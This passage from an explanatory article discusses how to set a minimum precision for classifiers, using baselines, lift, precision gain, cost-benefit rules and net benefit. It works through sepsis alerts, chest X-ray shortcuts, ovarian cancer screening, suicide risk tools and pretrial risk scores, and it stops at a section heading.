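| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 13% | 9 points | 3 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 26% | 20 points | 4 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 25% | 22 points | 7 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 20% | 18 points | 11 |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. At the same recall, the old version's precision was between 7% and 14%. The new version beats a random guess by at least 10 points in three of the four systems, but even in Oregon, where its precision was highest and the margin was 20 points, 74% of its alerts were wrong. One correct alert in four may be enough if a nurse takes a quick look at the patient, and far too few if the alert triggers antibiotics automatically.

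The margin is also a poor way to compare sites. MetroHealth has only the third-largest margin, although the model was best at distinguishing septic patients from others there, with an AUROC of 0.92 compared with 0.85 in Oregon. Precision was lower at MetroHealth because sepsis was rarer.

The result also depends on what counts as a case. The table counts each patient's encounter once. Wong and colleagues also counted every score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. Precision was then between 3% and 5%, so staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. A precision below 10% can't meet a 10-point margin at any prevalence. The model therefore passes in three of the four health systems if the hospital counts patients, but in none if it counts alerts.

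The choice of cut-off can also change whether a model passes. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently, without showing its scores to clinicians, on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of them. At a cut-off that balanced recall against false positives, the model caught 82.4% of cases with a precision of 11.4%. That precision, with an uncertainty of about 0.3 points either way, was far above the 2.9% expected by chance but fell short of a 10-point margin. At a higher cut-off, where the model caught 60% of cases, its precision was 20% and it would have passed. Precision never exceeded 50% at any cut-off, even at scores that few patients reached, so a hospital could have chosen a cut-off that met the margin but not one that made most alerts right.

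### Recognizing a group instead of a case

A classifier can beat a random guess by a wide margin without distinguishing between members of the same group. Suppose a population consists of two groups of 5,000 people. The condition affects 30% of one group and 2% of the other, so the overall prevalence is 16%. A classifier that flags everyone in the high-prevalence group has a precision of 30%, which is 14 points above that of a random guess. It also catches 1,500 of the 1,600 people with the condition, a recall of 94%.

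The group is usually something obvious, such as a patient's age or the hospital where a scan was taken, and the classifier is meant to find the affected people within each group. In the high-prevalence group, the program's precision equals the prevalence, so its margin is zero. In the other group, it flags nobody and misses all 100 people with the condition. Such a program might be useful if nobody knew who belonged to which group.

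Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A model that ranked images only by hospital reached an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set. From the study's counts, the combined prevalence was 10.3%, which is the precision expected from random guessing. Flagging every Mount Sinai image would give a precision of 34.2%, about 24 percentage points higher, without using any medical information.

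The networks could do the same. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both Mount Sinai and the NIH. A pneumonia network trained on images from both places had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH ones. To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, the researchers built training sets that varied only in how common pneumonia was at each site. When they made it ten times as common at one site as at the other, the networks did better on new images from those two sites but worse on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The networks had apparently learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia.

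The Boston sepsis results show a similar pattern. Most encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and sepsis was very rare among them. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, its prevalence was 10.0%. Flagging all of those patients would give a precision of 10.0%, a recall of 74% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The model's figures at the balanced cut-off were 11.4%, 82% and 19%. The comparison somewhat understates the model's usefulness, because the model may raise an alert before anyone has decided to admit the patient. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the model's advantage over a random guess came from separating patients sick enough to be admitted from the rest. Within the admitted group, its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

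Calculating precision and prevalence separately for each group reveals the problem, but summarising performance over all cut-offs can make it worse. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that the area under the precision-recall curve, a popular single score for rare targets, favours improvements in the higher-prevalence group when the groups differ enough. A developer who selects models by that score may choose one that works mainly for the group where positives are common.

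### A stronger baseline than a random guess

A useless strategy can often beat a random guess. In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the national language of Rwanda, into critical, urgent and routine. It is a one-person software project, no clinician has checked its labels, and nobody has used it with patients. The paper presents its results as evidence about testing methods and draws no conclusion about how good the model is.

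The project originally accepted any model that recognized at least 95% of critical messages, because missing a critical case was considered the worst error. One version passed with a recall of 97.49%, but it also labelled 7,633 of the 7,793 urgent messages as critical, so it had practically stopped using the urgent category. A criterion based on recall alone can't detect this, because labelling more messages critical never lowers recall.

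Bayizere compared the model with a strategy that calls every critical or urgent message critical. Of the 16,755 critical or urgent messages in the test set, 8,962 were critical, so this strategy has a precision of 0.5349. The model's precision on critical messages was slightly lower, at 0.5337, so it had learned essentially nothing about the difference between critical and urgent.

The model looks better when measured against a random guess. Critical messages made up 49.95% of the test set, including the routine messages, so the model beat random flagging by 3.4 points. That advantage came from leaving out the routine messages, which the merging strategy also does. The right comparison for a new classifier is therefore the best simple rule people could use without it, which for the chest X-rays was to look at the name of the hospital.

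The project already had an automatic check for this kind of failure, which raised a warning if recall was at least 0.9 and precision was below 0.5. The model's precision was 0.5337, so the check raised no warning. It used a fixed baseline of 0.5, but the correct baseline for this test set was 0.5349. Bayizere concludes that using any constant was the mistake, because the baseline changes with the composition of the test set. The recall criterion also rejected another version of the model that kept all three categories in use.

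Bayizere replaced the single criterion with three, all of which a model must meet:

- Recall on critical messages must be at least 0.95. The project inherited this figure, and Bayizere could not trace its source.
- The average of the F1 scores for the three categories must exceed 2/3. If a model abandons one category, its F1 there is zero and the average can't be higher than 2/3, even if the other two are perfect.
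- Precision on critical messages must exceed that of the merging strategy by at least 0.10. Bayizere says openly that nothing supports the 0.10, which is a placeholder for a clinical judgement that nobody has made.

The new criteria would have rejected the faulty model, but they can still accept a poor one. On this test set the minimum precision becomes 0.635. A model could handle routine messages perfectly and label as critical 95% of the critical messages and 62% of the urgent ones. If it labels the remaining critical messages urgent, its precision is 0.638 and its average F1 is 0.76, so it meets all three criteria while still sending most urgent patients to the critical queue. The formula for the margin shows that a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 is enough here, because critical messages make up 53% of the critical and urgent ones, which is close to the share at which a 10-point margin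 is easiest to meet.

The margin is also impossible to meet when critical messages make up more than 90% of the two categories combined, because the required precision then exceeds 1. In that case, Bayizere's program reports that it can't compute the criterion, so that a model doesn't fail because of the test set's makeup.

These figures are weak evidence because a program generated all 17,942 test messages from nine sentences by adding different greetings, times and closing lines. Half of the messages came from a single sentence. The model's precision was 0.0012 below the merging strategy's, a difference that means nothing with only nine sentences. The baseline also depends on how many variations the program happened to generate from each sentence. Bayizere's own deployment test, which counts distinct sentences, returns no verdict on this set. The finding that still holds is that the acceptance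 criterion passed a model that had stopped identifying one of its three categories.

### What a margin is good for

Requiring a margin over the baseline is a quick, useful check for broken or degenerate models, such as a classifier that flags everything, flags at random or has its labels reversed. The check needs only precision and prevalence. In the KinyaMed project, a copy of the model loaded without any error even though it lacked its tokenizer, the component that converts text into units the model can process. The model treated every word as unknown and gave answers that looked normal but did not depend on what the patient had written. Comparing its precision with the baseline on labelled messages would have revealed a fault, but not its cause. Bayizere recommends reporting the precision of the merging strategy next to any recall figure for a single category. A model that fails such a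 check should not be deployed, but passing shows only that the model has learned something.

Lift, the ratio of precision to the baseline, is more useful than the margin when reviewers have time for only a limited number of cases. It has a second interpretation that makes this clear. Precision is true positives divided by flags, and prevalence is positives divided by cases. Rearranging the ratio of the two gives

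lift = recall / share of cases flagged

Suppose that reviewers can check 500 of 10,000 cases and that 100 of the 10,000 are positive. If they choose at random, they will find about 5 positives. If they check the 500 cases that a classifier scores highest, and its lift on those cases is 6, they will find six times as many, or about 30. Only 6% of the cases they check will be positive, but the classifier still helps if they were going to check 500 cases anyway.

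Lift depends on how many cases people can review. *Is it worth it?* (2018) proposes ranking test cases by score, dividing them into tenths and calculating the share of all positives in each tenth, which it calls gain. In one of its examples, two models each have half the positives in their top tenth. The first model has the remaining half in its second tenth, while the second model has none there. A team that can review a tenth of the cases has no reason to prefer either model. A team that can review a fifth will find every positive with the first model, for a lift of 5, but only half of them with the second, for a lift of 2.5.

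Lift has the same weakness as the margin when used as a deployment criterion. J. P. Finley's tornado forecasts had a lift of about 15, but 72% of them were wrong. If one case in 10,000 is positive, a lift of 10 means that one flag in 1,000 is correct. Lift also cannot exceed 1 divided by the prevalence. When half the cases are positive, even a perfect classifier has a lift of only 2, so a rule requiring a lift of 3 would reject it. Lift helps a team decide which cases to review first, but not whether the review is worthwhile.

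### Precision gain

Flach and Kull proposed a more sophisticated rescaling, precision gain, which is 0 for a random guess and 1 for a perfect classifier at any prevalence:

precision gain = (precision − p) / ((1 − p) × precision)

The formula is easier to understand through the reciprocal of precision, which is the number of flags reviewers have to check to find one true positive. At 1% prevalence, that number is 100 for random flags and 1 for a perfect classifier. A classifier with 11% precision reduces it to about 9. This eliminates 91 of the 99 unnecessary checks per true positive, so the precision gain is 0.92. Flach and Kull work with reciprocals because F1, a harmonic mean, averages the reciprocals of precision and recall. They argue that ordinary averages of precision are misleading, and that their scale lets researchers average results and compare models properly.

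Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, shows that precision gain has a simpler form:

precision gain = 1 − false-positive rate / recall

The fraction is 1 divided by the likelihood ratio, so precision gain contains the same information as the likelihood ratio on a scale that ends at 1. Because precision gain does not depend on prevalence, it is convenient for comparing results from test sets with different prevalences but unsuitable as a deployment criterion. The classifier from the previous section, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, has a precision gain of 0.94 whether half the cases are positive or one in 1,000, although its precision is 94.7% in the first case and 1.8% in the second.

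When positives are rare, classifiers with very different precision can also have similarly high precision gain. At 1% prevalence, raising precision from 11% to 50% cuts the number of flags reviewers check per true positive from 9 to 2, but raises precision gain only from 0.92 to 0.99. At MetroHealth, where four out of five sepsis alerts were wrong, the precision gain was 0.93.

Researchers still use the measure. *meval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating medical models, includes a new implementation of the area under Flach and Kull's curve, which plots precision gain against recall gain, a similar quantity for recall. However, Siblini et al. (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, found this area "hardly usable" when positives are extremely rare. They illustrate this with a fraud detector at 0.3% prevalence. At that prevalence, a classifier that misses half of all fraud already has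 a recall gain of 0.997, so nearly the whole curve lies close to one edge of the graph.

Any rescaling of this kind fixes two points, the random guess and the perfect classifier, but doesn't determine where between them a classifier becomes acceptable. At a given prevalence, a minimum margin, lift or precision gain is equivalent to some minimum precision. A minimum precision gain of 0.9, for example, means a minimum precision of 91% when half the cases are positive and 9% when one in 100 is. Someone still has to decide whether 9% is enough by weighing the harm of a wrong flag against the benefit of a correct one.

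## How a minimum precision follows from costs and benefits

Once someone has judged how much good a correct flag does relative to the harm of a wrong one, simple algebra gives the minimum precision.

### The cost rule

Let B be the benefit of a correct flag and C the harm of a wrong one, each compared with leaving the case alone. The flags do more good than harm overall if

precision × B ≥ (1 − precision) × C

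which rearranges to

precision ≥ C / (B + C)

If the benefit of a correct flag (B) equals the harm of a wrong one (C), the minimum precision is 50%. If B is nine times C, the minimum is 10%, and if C is nine times B, it is 90%. Only the ratio of C to B matters, so nobody has to express either in money or years of life. The harm of missing a positive doesn't need a separate term, because it is the benefit B that a flag would have brought.

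In terms of odds, the rule requires the odds that a flagged case is positive to be at least C / B. By Bayes' rule, the classifier therefore needs

likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − prevalence) / prevalence × C / B

Bossuyt, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers*, recommend this calculation for early research on cancer tests, where researchers seldom justify their accuracy targets. Kerr (2021), in *Target Performance for Early Phase Biomarker Research*, works through the same three applications and gives two ways to find the ratio C / B. The first is to ask how many healthy people it is worth examining to find one who is ill. If the answer is N, then C / B is 1/N. The second is to ask for the lowest risk at which the action is worthwhile. That risk equals C / (B + C), which is the minimum precision.

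| What the test predicts | What a flag leads to | Prevalence | Judgement about costs | Minimum precision | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence of stage 1 colon cancer | Chemotherapy | 10% | Worthwhile at 30% risk | 30% | 3.9 |
| Breast cancer between routine screenings | Two extra mammograms | 0.15% | 250 women examined per cancer | 0.4% | 2.7 |
| Ovarian cancer | Surgery | 0.025% | 9 unnecessary operations per cancer | 10% | 444 |

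The 30% minimum for colon cancer comes from existing practice. Doctors routinely offer chemotherapy to stage 3 patients, whose risk of recurrence without it is 30%, so they evidently consider it worthwhile at that risk. The true minimum might be lower, because doctors might also consider chemotherapy worthwhile at a lower risk.

The breast cancer test can be weak because an extra mammogram does little harm. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it would be useful even if it caught only 13% of cancers. The ovarian cancer test needs a likelihood ratio 167 times as large, because the disease is rarer (a factor of 6) and unnecessary surgery does more harm relative to the benefit of finding a cancer (a factor of 28).

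### Net benefit

The cost rule can tell a developer whether a classifier is worth using, but not which of two acceptable classifiers is better. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 as part of a method called decision curve analysis, can do both. With the formula in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* rewritten in terms of B and C, it is

net benefit = prevalence × recall − (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × C / B

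Let B be the benefit of a true positive and C the cost of a false positive. Net benefit is the number of true positives per case screened, minus the number of false positives per case screened multiplied by C / B. It is zero when precision is exactly C / (B + C), and positive when precision is higher.

The classifier in the first section correctly flagged 80 of 10,000 messages and wrongly flagged 198. If a correct flag does four times as much good as a wrong one does harm, the minimum precision is 20%, and the classifier passes with a precision of 28.8%. Its net benefit is 80 − 198/4, or 30.5 per 10,000 messages, which is equivalent to catching 30.5 dangerous messages with no false alarms. Among classifiers that meet the minimum, one with higher precision can still have a lower net benefit. For example, a more cautious classifier that made 20 correct flags and 5 wrong ones would have a precision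 of 80% but a net benefit of only 18.75, because it would catch 60 fewer dangerous messages.

Vickers and Elkin's method compares a classifier with two policies, acting on nobody and acting on everybody. The cost rule compares it only with acting on nobody, which is usually the right comparison when positives are rare. If prevalence is above the minimum precision, acting on everybody does net good, and a classifier has to improve on that. Doctors who offer chemotherapy to all stage 3 colon cancer patients, for example, would need a test that identifies those who can safely go without it, and the precision of the test's flags doesn't measure how well it does that.

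*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, traces the calculation to a formula in the philosopher C. S. Peirce's 1884 discussion of J. P. Finley's tornado forecasts. Finley issued 100 tornado warnings, and 28 were right. The warnings did net good if the benefit of a correct one was at least 2.6 times the harm of a false alarm.

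### Average and marginal flags

A classifier can meet the minimum on average while many of its flags do more harm than good. Suppose the 278 flags in the message example fall into three bands by score, and B is again four times C. In the last column, each wrong flag counts as one unit of harm and each correct flag as four units of benefit.

| Score | Flags | Correct | Precision | Benefit minus harm |
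|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 78 | 60 | 77% | +222 |
| Medium | 100 | 15 | 15% | −25 |
| Low | 100 | 5 | 5% | −75 |
| All | 278 | 80 | 28.8% | +122 |

The classifier as a whole meets the 20% minimum, but raising the cut-off to keep only the high-scoring flags would increase the total from 122 to 222, even though recall would fall from 80% to 60%. The best cut-off is the score at which a flag has a 20% chance of being correct, so the minimum has to apply to the lowest-scoring flags as well as to the average. A developer can check the lowest-scoring flags by labelling a separate sample from just above the cut-off.

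*Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* (Normolle, Ruffin and Brenner, 2007) expresses the same idea with the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves. The slope at each point is the likelihood ratio for the score at that cut-off, and the best cut-off is where the slope equals (1 − prevalence) / prevalence × C / B. In the paper's example, cancer affects 300 people in 100,000 and missing a case counts as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a slope of 3.3. Lowering the cut-off is then worthwhile as long as recall rises by more than 3.3 percentage points for each point added to the false-positive rate.

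The rule also applies to a single case. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it for a doctor who knows a patient's probability of disease and should treat when that probability exceeds C / (B + C). If a classifier's scores are reliable probabilities, the cut-off should therefore equal the minimum precision. Almost every flagged case will then have a probability above the minimum, so the classifier's overall precision will also exceed it. A classifier whose overall precision only just reaches the minimum is probably flagging too many cases, unless all its flags are about equally reliable.

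### Working back from ten operations per cancer

Ovarian cancer is a good test of the rule because a false positive can lead to unnecessary surgery. In 1989, Bast and Jacobs proposed that a screening programme should lead to at most ten operations for each cancer it finds. This sets a minimum precision of 10% and implies that finding a cancer is worth nine unnecessary operations. The limit was based on judgement rather than measured costs, and *Potential Markers for Detection and Monitoring of Ovarian Cancer* describes it as a "feeling" among many of the cancer specialists involved.

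Skates (2020), in *Early Detection of Ovarian Cancer*, uses this limit to calculate how specific a blood test must be. He points out that specificities of 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% and 99.8% all sound high, although the false-positive rate is 50 times as large at 90% as at 99.8%. Patients, surgeons and insurers can judge a number of operations per cancer much more easily than a specificity.

Skates's calculation starts from an annual incidence of 1 in 2,500 among postmenopausal women. To stay well above the minimum precision, he aims for one cancer in every five operations, which is 500 times the starting rate. Women with a positive blood test have an ultrasound scan before anyone considers surgery, and screening trials had found that the scan cut the number of false positives tenfold. The blood test therefore has to supply the remaining factor of 50. Skates equates this with a false-positive rate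 of 1 in 50, or a specificity of 98%.

Han, Bedia and colleagues (2024), in *Autoantibodies, antigen-autoantibody complexes and antigens complement CA125 for early detection*, use the same derivation to choose the specificity at which they compare blood markers. They say the derivation is approximate and assumes high sensitivity. With 80% recall, Skates's own goal, the combined likelihood ratio is 0.80 / (0.02 × 0.10), or 400. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 2,499 by 400 gives odds of 0.16 and a precision of 13.8%. That is about seven operations per cancer, which is within the limit of ten but misses the target of five. Even perfect recall would give a precision of only 16.7%, below the 20% that the target requires, because Skates multiplies the probability by 500, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies the odds.

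The table repeats the exact calculation for 250,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, with 80% recall and the same tenfold reduction from ultrasound.

| Specificity of blood test | Cancers found | Unnecessary operations | Precision | Operations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 2,499 | 3.1% | 32 |
| 95% | 80 | 1,250 | 6.0% | 17 |
| 98% | 80 | 500 | 13.8% | 7.2 |
| 99% | 80 | 250 | 24% | 4.1 |
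| 99.8% | 80 | 50 | 62% | 1.6 |

Reaching a precision of one in five would take a specificity of about 98.7%. The shortcut does more damage when it leaves no safety margin. One published requirement for ovarian screening as a whole is more than 99.6% specificity and 75% sensitivity, to reach a precision of 10%. A programme that barely met both figures would have a precision of 7%, or 14 operations per cancer.

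Kerr's version of the problem sets a much easier target for the blood test, whose false-positive rate could be as high as 7.5% at 80% recall. Kerr uses a slightly lower incidence, 1 in 4,000, but the main difference is the ultrasound's false-positive rate. Kerr's calculation puts this at 1.8%, assuming that the two tests' errors are independent, which Kerr calls a "big assumption". Skates's tenfold reduction means that the scan wrongly confirms about 10% of the blood test's false positives. If a scan with that 10% rate followed Kerr's blood test, precision would be 2%, or about 50 operations per cancer.

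Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the second test's error rates are measured on cases that the first test flagged. A benign ovarian condition may make both tests look abnormal, and then the scan removes fewer false positives than its overall error rate suggests. The same problem can affect AI safety filters run in sequence. If the harmless messages that a fast classifier wrongly flags also tend to be flagged by the model that checks them, testing the two separately will overestimate their combined precision.

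### A trial that met the minimum and saved no lives

The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) randomly assigned 202,638 postmenopausal women to an annual blood test, with an ultrasound scan if the result suggested a high risk; an annual ultrasound scan alone; or no screening. Women were told during the consent process to expect at most ten operations per cancer found. *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial* (Jacobs, Menon and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of the operations. Precision here excludes the few operations that found other kinds of cancer.

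| | Blood test, then ultrasound | Ultrasound alone |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that found ovarian or peritoneal cancer | 212 | 164 |
| Operations that found benign or normal tissue | 488 | 1,634 |
| Precision | 30% | 9% |
| Operations per cancer | 3.3 | 11 |
| Recall for ovarian cancer | 84% | 73% |

The blood test followed by ultrasound easily met the limit of ten operations, while ultrasound alone narrowly failed. Precision was higher than Skates's assumptions predict partly because the cancers were more common, at about one per 1,370 annual screens in the blood-test group. At one per 2,500, the same error rates would have given a precision of 19%. Precision also depends on what counts as a correct flag. *Risk Algorithm Using Serial Biomarker Measurements Doubles the Number of Screen-Detected Cancers* (Menon, Ryan and colleagues, 2015) counts only invasive cancers, and only from the annual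 rounds after the first. By that count, 133 of 640 operations were correct, or 21%.

The same paper gives an example of the gap between average and marginal flags. At first, the organizers sent a woman for a scan if the algorithm put her risk of cancer above 1 in 500. They wanted to flag about 2% of women this way, so in 2005 they lowered the cut-off to 1 in 1,000 to keep the share steady. If 2% of the later annual screens were flagged, about 1 in 60 of those flagged belonged to a woman with an invasive cancer, a far higher rate than the 1 in 1,000 at the cut-off. The organizers changed the cut-off to keep the workload steady, not because the harm of a scan or the benefit of finding a cancer had changed.

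*Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) found that neither kind of screening significantly reduced deaths from the disease. After a median of 16 years, about 0.6% of the women in each group had died of it. In the blood-test group, 47% more cancers than expected were diagnosed at stage I and 25% fewer at stage IV, the most advanced, but diagnoses at stages III and IV combined fell by only about 10%. The researchers concluded that they could not recommend screening for the general population.

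The limit of ten operations was based on the assumption that finding a cancer early was valuable. If early detection does not change what happens to a woman, B is close to zero and the minimum precision is close to 100%. Even with a modest benefit, the trial's precision might have been too low. Suppose that people would accept nine unnecessary operations for each woman whom early detection helps, and that it helps one in five of the women whose cancers it finds. The average benefit of a correct flag is then 1.8 times the harm of a wrong one, and the minimum precision is 36%, which is higher than the trial achieved.

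A correct flag can also do harm. *Cost-effectiveness of screening for ovarian cancer amongst postmenopausal women* used the trial's results at 11 years, when a reduction in deaths still looked possible. It estimated that the combined harm from treating false positives and treating real cancers earlier outweighed the benefit up to that point. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that even a test that meets its accuracy target needs a study of how its use affects patients.

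The cost rule also leaves out the burden of screening people who are not flagged. This burden is often negligible for software, but the blood-test group had 494 annual screens for each operation in the table. If one screen did a thousandth as much harm as an unnecessary operation, screening would add the harm of about half an unnecessary operation for every operation performed, and the minimum precision would rise from 10% to 15%.

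### Asking people for the ratio

Doctors who would struggle to put a number on C / B may still know what they would do with a particular group of patients. Day (2016), in *Planning clinically relevant biomarker validation studies*, elicits this judgment using the "number needed to treat", the number of patients that doctors must treat for one to benefit. The doctor leading a study imagines a list of patients, exactly one of whom will benefit from treatment, without knowing which one. The doctor then gives the longest list on which they would be comfortable treating everyone and the shortest on which they would be comfortable treating no one. Day calls the lengths in between the "discomfort range".

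In one consultation, the subject was a skin lymphoma that progresses rapidly in about 15% of early-stage patients. The lead investigator would give aggressive treatment to everyone if one patient in two needed it, and to nobody if only one in 30 did. A useful test therefore has to produce a flagged group in which at least half the patients will progress and an unflagged group in which at most one in 30 will. The share of patients that such a test flags follows from the prevalence:

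share flagged = (prevalence − 1/30) / (1/2 − 1/30) = 25%

Of 1,000 patients, 150 will progress. The test flags 250 patients, of whom 125 will progress. Of the 750 it does not flag, 25 will progress. Its recall is therefore 125/150, or 83.3%, and its specificity is 725/850, or 85.3%. Day calls this calculation "contra-Bayes" because it runs Bayes' rule backwards, from the desired results to the error rates.

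Someone with a definite value for B/C would have no discomfort range, since both limits would be 1 + B/C. Here, the limits of 2 and 30 imply that a correct flag does between 1 and 29 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. Day's method requires a test good enough that nobody has to choose a value within that range.

The exercise also exposes requirements that make no sense. One researcher said that a precision of 15% would be enough, as long as 70% of unflagged patients didn't need treatment. That would mean treating flagged patients when one in 6.7 benefits, but not treating unflagged patients when one in 3.3 would benefit. Another researcher asked for 30% recall and 70% specificity, which flagging 30% of patients at random would achieve.

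Day counts patients as true positives only if they benefit from being flagged. One proposed test would have told doctors which patients with endometrial cancer to refer to a specialist surgeon, who might find that the cancer had spread. Finding the spread helps a patient only if it changes her treatment and the new treatment works, so Day would count only those patients, even though their number is harder to estimate. If the ovarian cancer researchers had defined a correct flag in this way, their minimum would have referred to lives saved or prolonged rather than cancers found.

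### One prediction, several minimums

The minimum belongs to the action as much as to the classifier, and suicide prevention provides an extreme example. Ross and colleagues (2021) calculated how precise a prediction would have to be for prevention in US primary care to be cost-effective. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* reports their results for tools with 95% specificity:

| Action after a flag | Minimum precision for suicide attempts | Minimum precision for suicide deaths |
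|---|---|---|
| Safety planning and phone calls | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |

A programme of phone calls can therefore be worth its cost even when 124 of every 125 people flagged would not have attempted suicide. The minimum precision for therapy is more than twice as high because therapy takes more resources. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* describes a questionnaire-based score with 82% recall and 86% specificity for suicide attempts, and concludes that the score meets Ross and colleagues' standard for accuracy.

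Other researchers reject prediction altogether at similar precision. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, cite a 1983 study in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were wrong and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They argue that services should instead give all their patients an adequate standard of care. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, low precision has led guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand to advise against using risk assessments for prediction.

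A precision of 3.7% is far too low to justify confining someone to a hospital, but it is well above every figure in the table. The comparison is loose, since the studies cover different patients and periods. Still, low precision alone can't settle the dispute, because the minimum precision for a phone call is so low. The stronger argument for universal care is that if the minimum for some kind of help is lower than the prevalence among a clinic's patients, offering it to all of them already does net good, and restricting it to flagged patients would leave out many of those who later die.

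### Whether the minimum can be reached

A minimum derived from costs may be higher than any available classifier can achieve. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) argues that this is true of the tools US courts use to predict whether defendants will commit violence if released before trial. Between 2% and 5% of defendants are typically rearrested for a violent felony in that period. At a rate of 3%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 32 for half its flags to be right, and 97 for three-quarters of them to be. Pollanen estimates that existing tools have ratios between 2 and 6.

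The most direct evidence comes from public data on 4,743 people scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, in Broward County, Florida. Its high-risk flag for violence had a recall of 39.6% and a false-positive rate of 9.2%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Precision was 47%, but the study that produced the data defined violent reoffending broadly, with a prevalence of 17.3%. At a prevalence of 3%, the same likelihood ratio would give a precision of 12%.

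Applied in reverse, the cost rule shows what someone must believe to defend such a tool. At 12% precision, detaining everyone flagged does more good than harm only if preventing one violent offence outweighs wrongly detaining seven or eight people. This also assumes that detention prevents the offence. Pollanen cites a cost-benefit analysis by the legal scholars Stevenson and Mayson, who put the probability of offending needed to justify detention well above 50%. On their view, wrongly detaining one person is worse than failing to prevent one offence, and the tools fall far short of the required probability.

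Adjusting the tool helps little. Recalibration rescales scores to match observed frequencies but leaves defendants in the same order, so it cannot improve the likelihood ratio at a cut-off that flags the same people. A much higher cut-off might raise precision above 50%, but Pollanen expects it to flag very few people and miss most of those who go on to commit violence.

Judges detain the defendants they consider most dangerous, so rearrest rates among those released may understate the true risk. Pollanen calculates that doubling the prevalence to 6% to allow for this would still leave a required likelihood ratio of about 16. The mathematics is Bayes' rule, so the argument depends on the estimated likelihood ratios of 2 to 6, which come from one public dataset and from summary scores for other tools. That estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion about detention.

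A classifier can reach a high minimum precision even when what it screens for is rare. Ovarian cancer is much rarer than violent rearrest, but the blood test followed by ultrasound had a likelihood ratio of about 600 in UKCTOCS, well over 100 times that of COMPAS. A growing tumour can raise a protein in the blood and show up on a scan, whereas a criminal record contains much weaker evidence about what someone will do in the next few months. A weak classifier can also be good enough for a mild action. The Durham Risk Score's likelihood ratio of about 5.9 is in the same range as those of the tools Pollanen criticizes, but Pollanen does not rule out using predictions for purposes that leave people at liberty.

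### Disputed costs, and who bears them

The most common objection to the cost rule is that nobody knows B and C. According to the radiotherapy paper that traces net benefit to Peirce, they are impossible to measure in most applications. But any minimum precision implies a ratio between them, even if it was chosen without discussing costs. A developer who requires 90% precision implicitly treats a wrong flag as nine times as bad as a correct one is good. Stating the ratio lets other people challenge it, and if they can't agree on one, the developer can test whether the decision changes across a range of plausible ratios.

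Harms and benefits also differ between people. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes their ratio as subjective and likely to vary from one clinician or patient to another, while Bossuyt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes some uniformity. The rule still works for the total balance of good and harm if B is the average benefit among correctly flagged cases and C is the average harm among wrongly flagged ones. If a spam filter wrongly flags mostly job offers and invoices, C is the harm of losing those, which is much greater than the harm of losing a typical legitimate email. Where the person affected can choose, as a patient usually can before surgery, a doctor can explain how often such flags are right and let the patient apply a personal minimum.

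Precision can differ between groups even when costs do not. Pollanen gives a constructed example in which 3% of people in each of two groups will commit violence, but heavier policing has given the harmless members of one group longer records. The same tool has a precision of 64% in the lightly policed group and 11% in the heavily policed one. If the minimum were 50%, the tool would be acceptable only for the lightly policed group, but a single average across both groups would not show this.

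A minimum is hardest to set when one party chooses it and others bear the harm. Suppose that each fraudulent account left open costs a platform $100 and its victims $500, while each wrongful closure costs the platform $20 and the customer $400. The platform would accept a precision of 17% if it counted only its own losses, but the minimum is 41% when everyone's losses are counted. Skates's procedure for setting medical targets guards against overlooking harm to others by listing everyone affected, from patients and surgeons to regulators and insurers, and requiring that benefits exceed harms for all of them.

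Adding up everyone's gains and losses still assumes that a benefit to one person can make up for a harm to another. This is easier to accept in ovarian screening, where each woman who volunteers could be the one with cancer or one of those who have an unnecessary operation, and can decide whether to take that risk. A defendant wrongly held in jail has not agreed to such a risk, and the benefit goes mainly to other people. Someone who thinks this makes the harm count for more can raise C, which raises the minimum. But no value of C can represent the view that benefits to others never justify jailing a person on a prediction, because that view is incompatible with the cost rule itself.

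## How institutions have set the bar in practice

In 2015 a committee in England set a minimum precision of 3% for referring patients with suspected cancer. In 2026 the UK's online safety regulator drafted accuracy standards without a minimum precision for software that detects terrorism and child abuse content. The regulator had a good reason to leave it out, but that reason doesn't explain why the draft also has no limit on false positives.

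### A 3% minimum for cancer referrals

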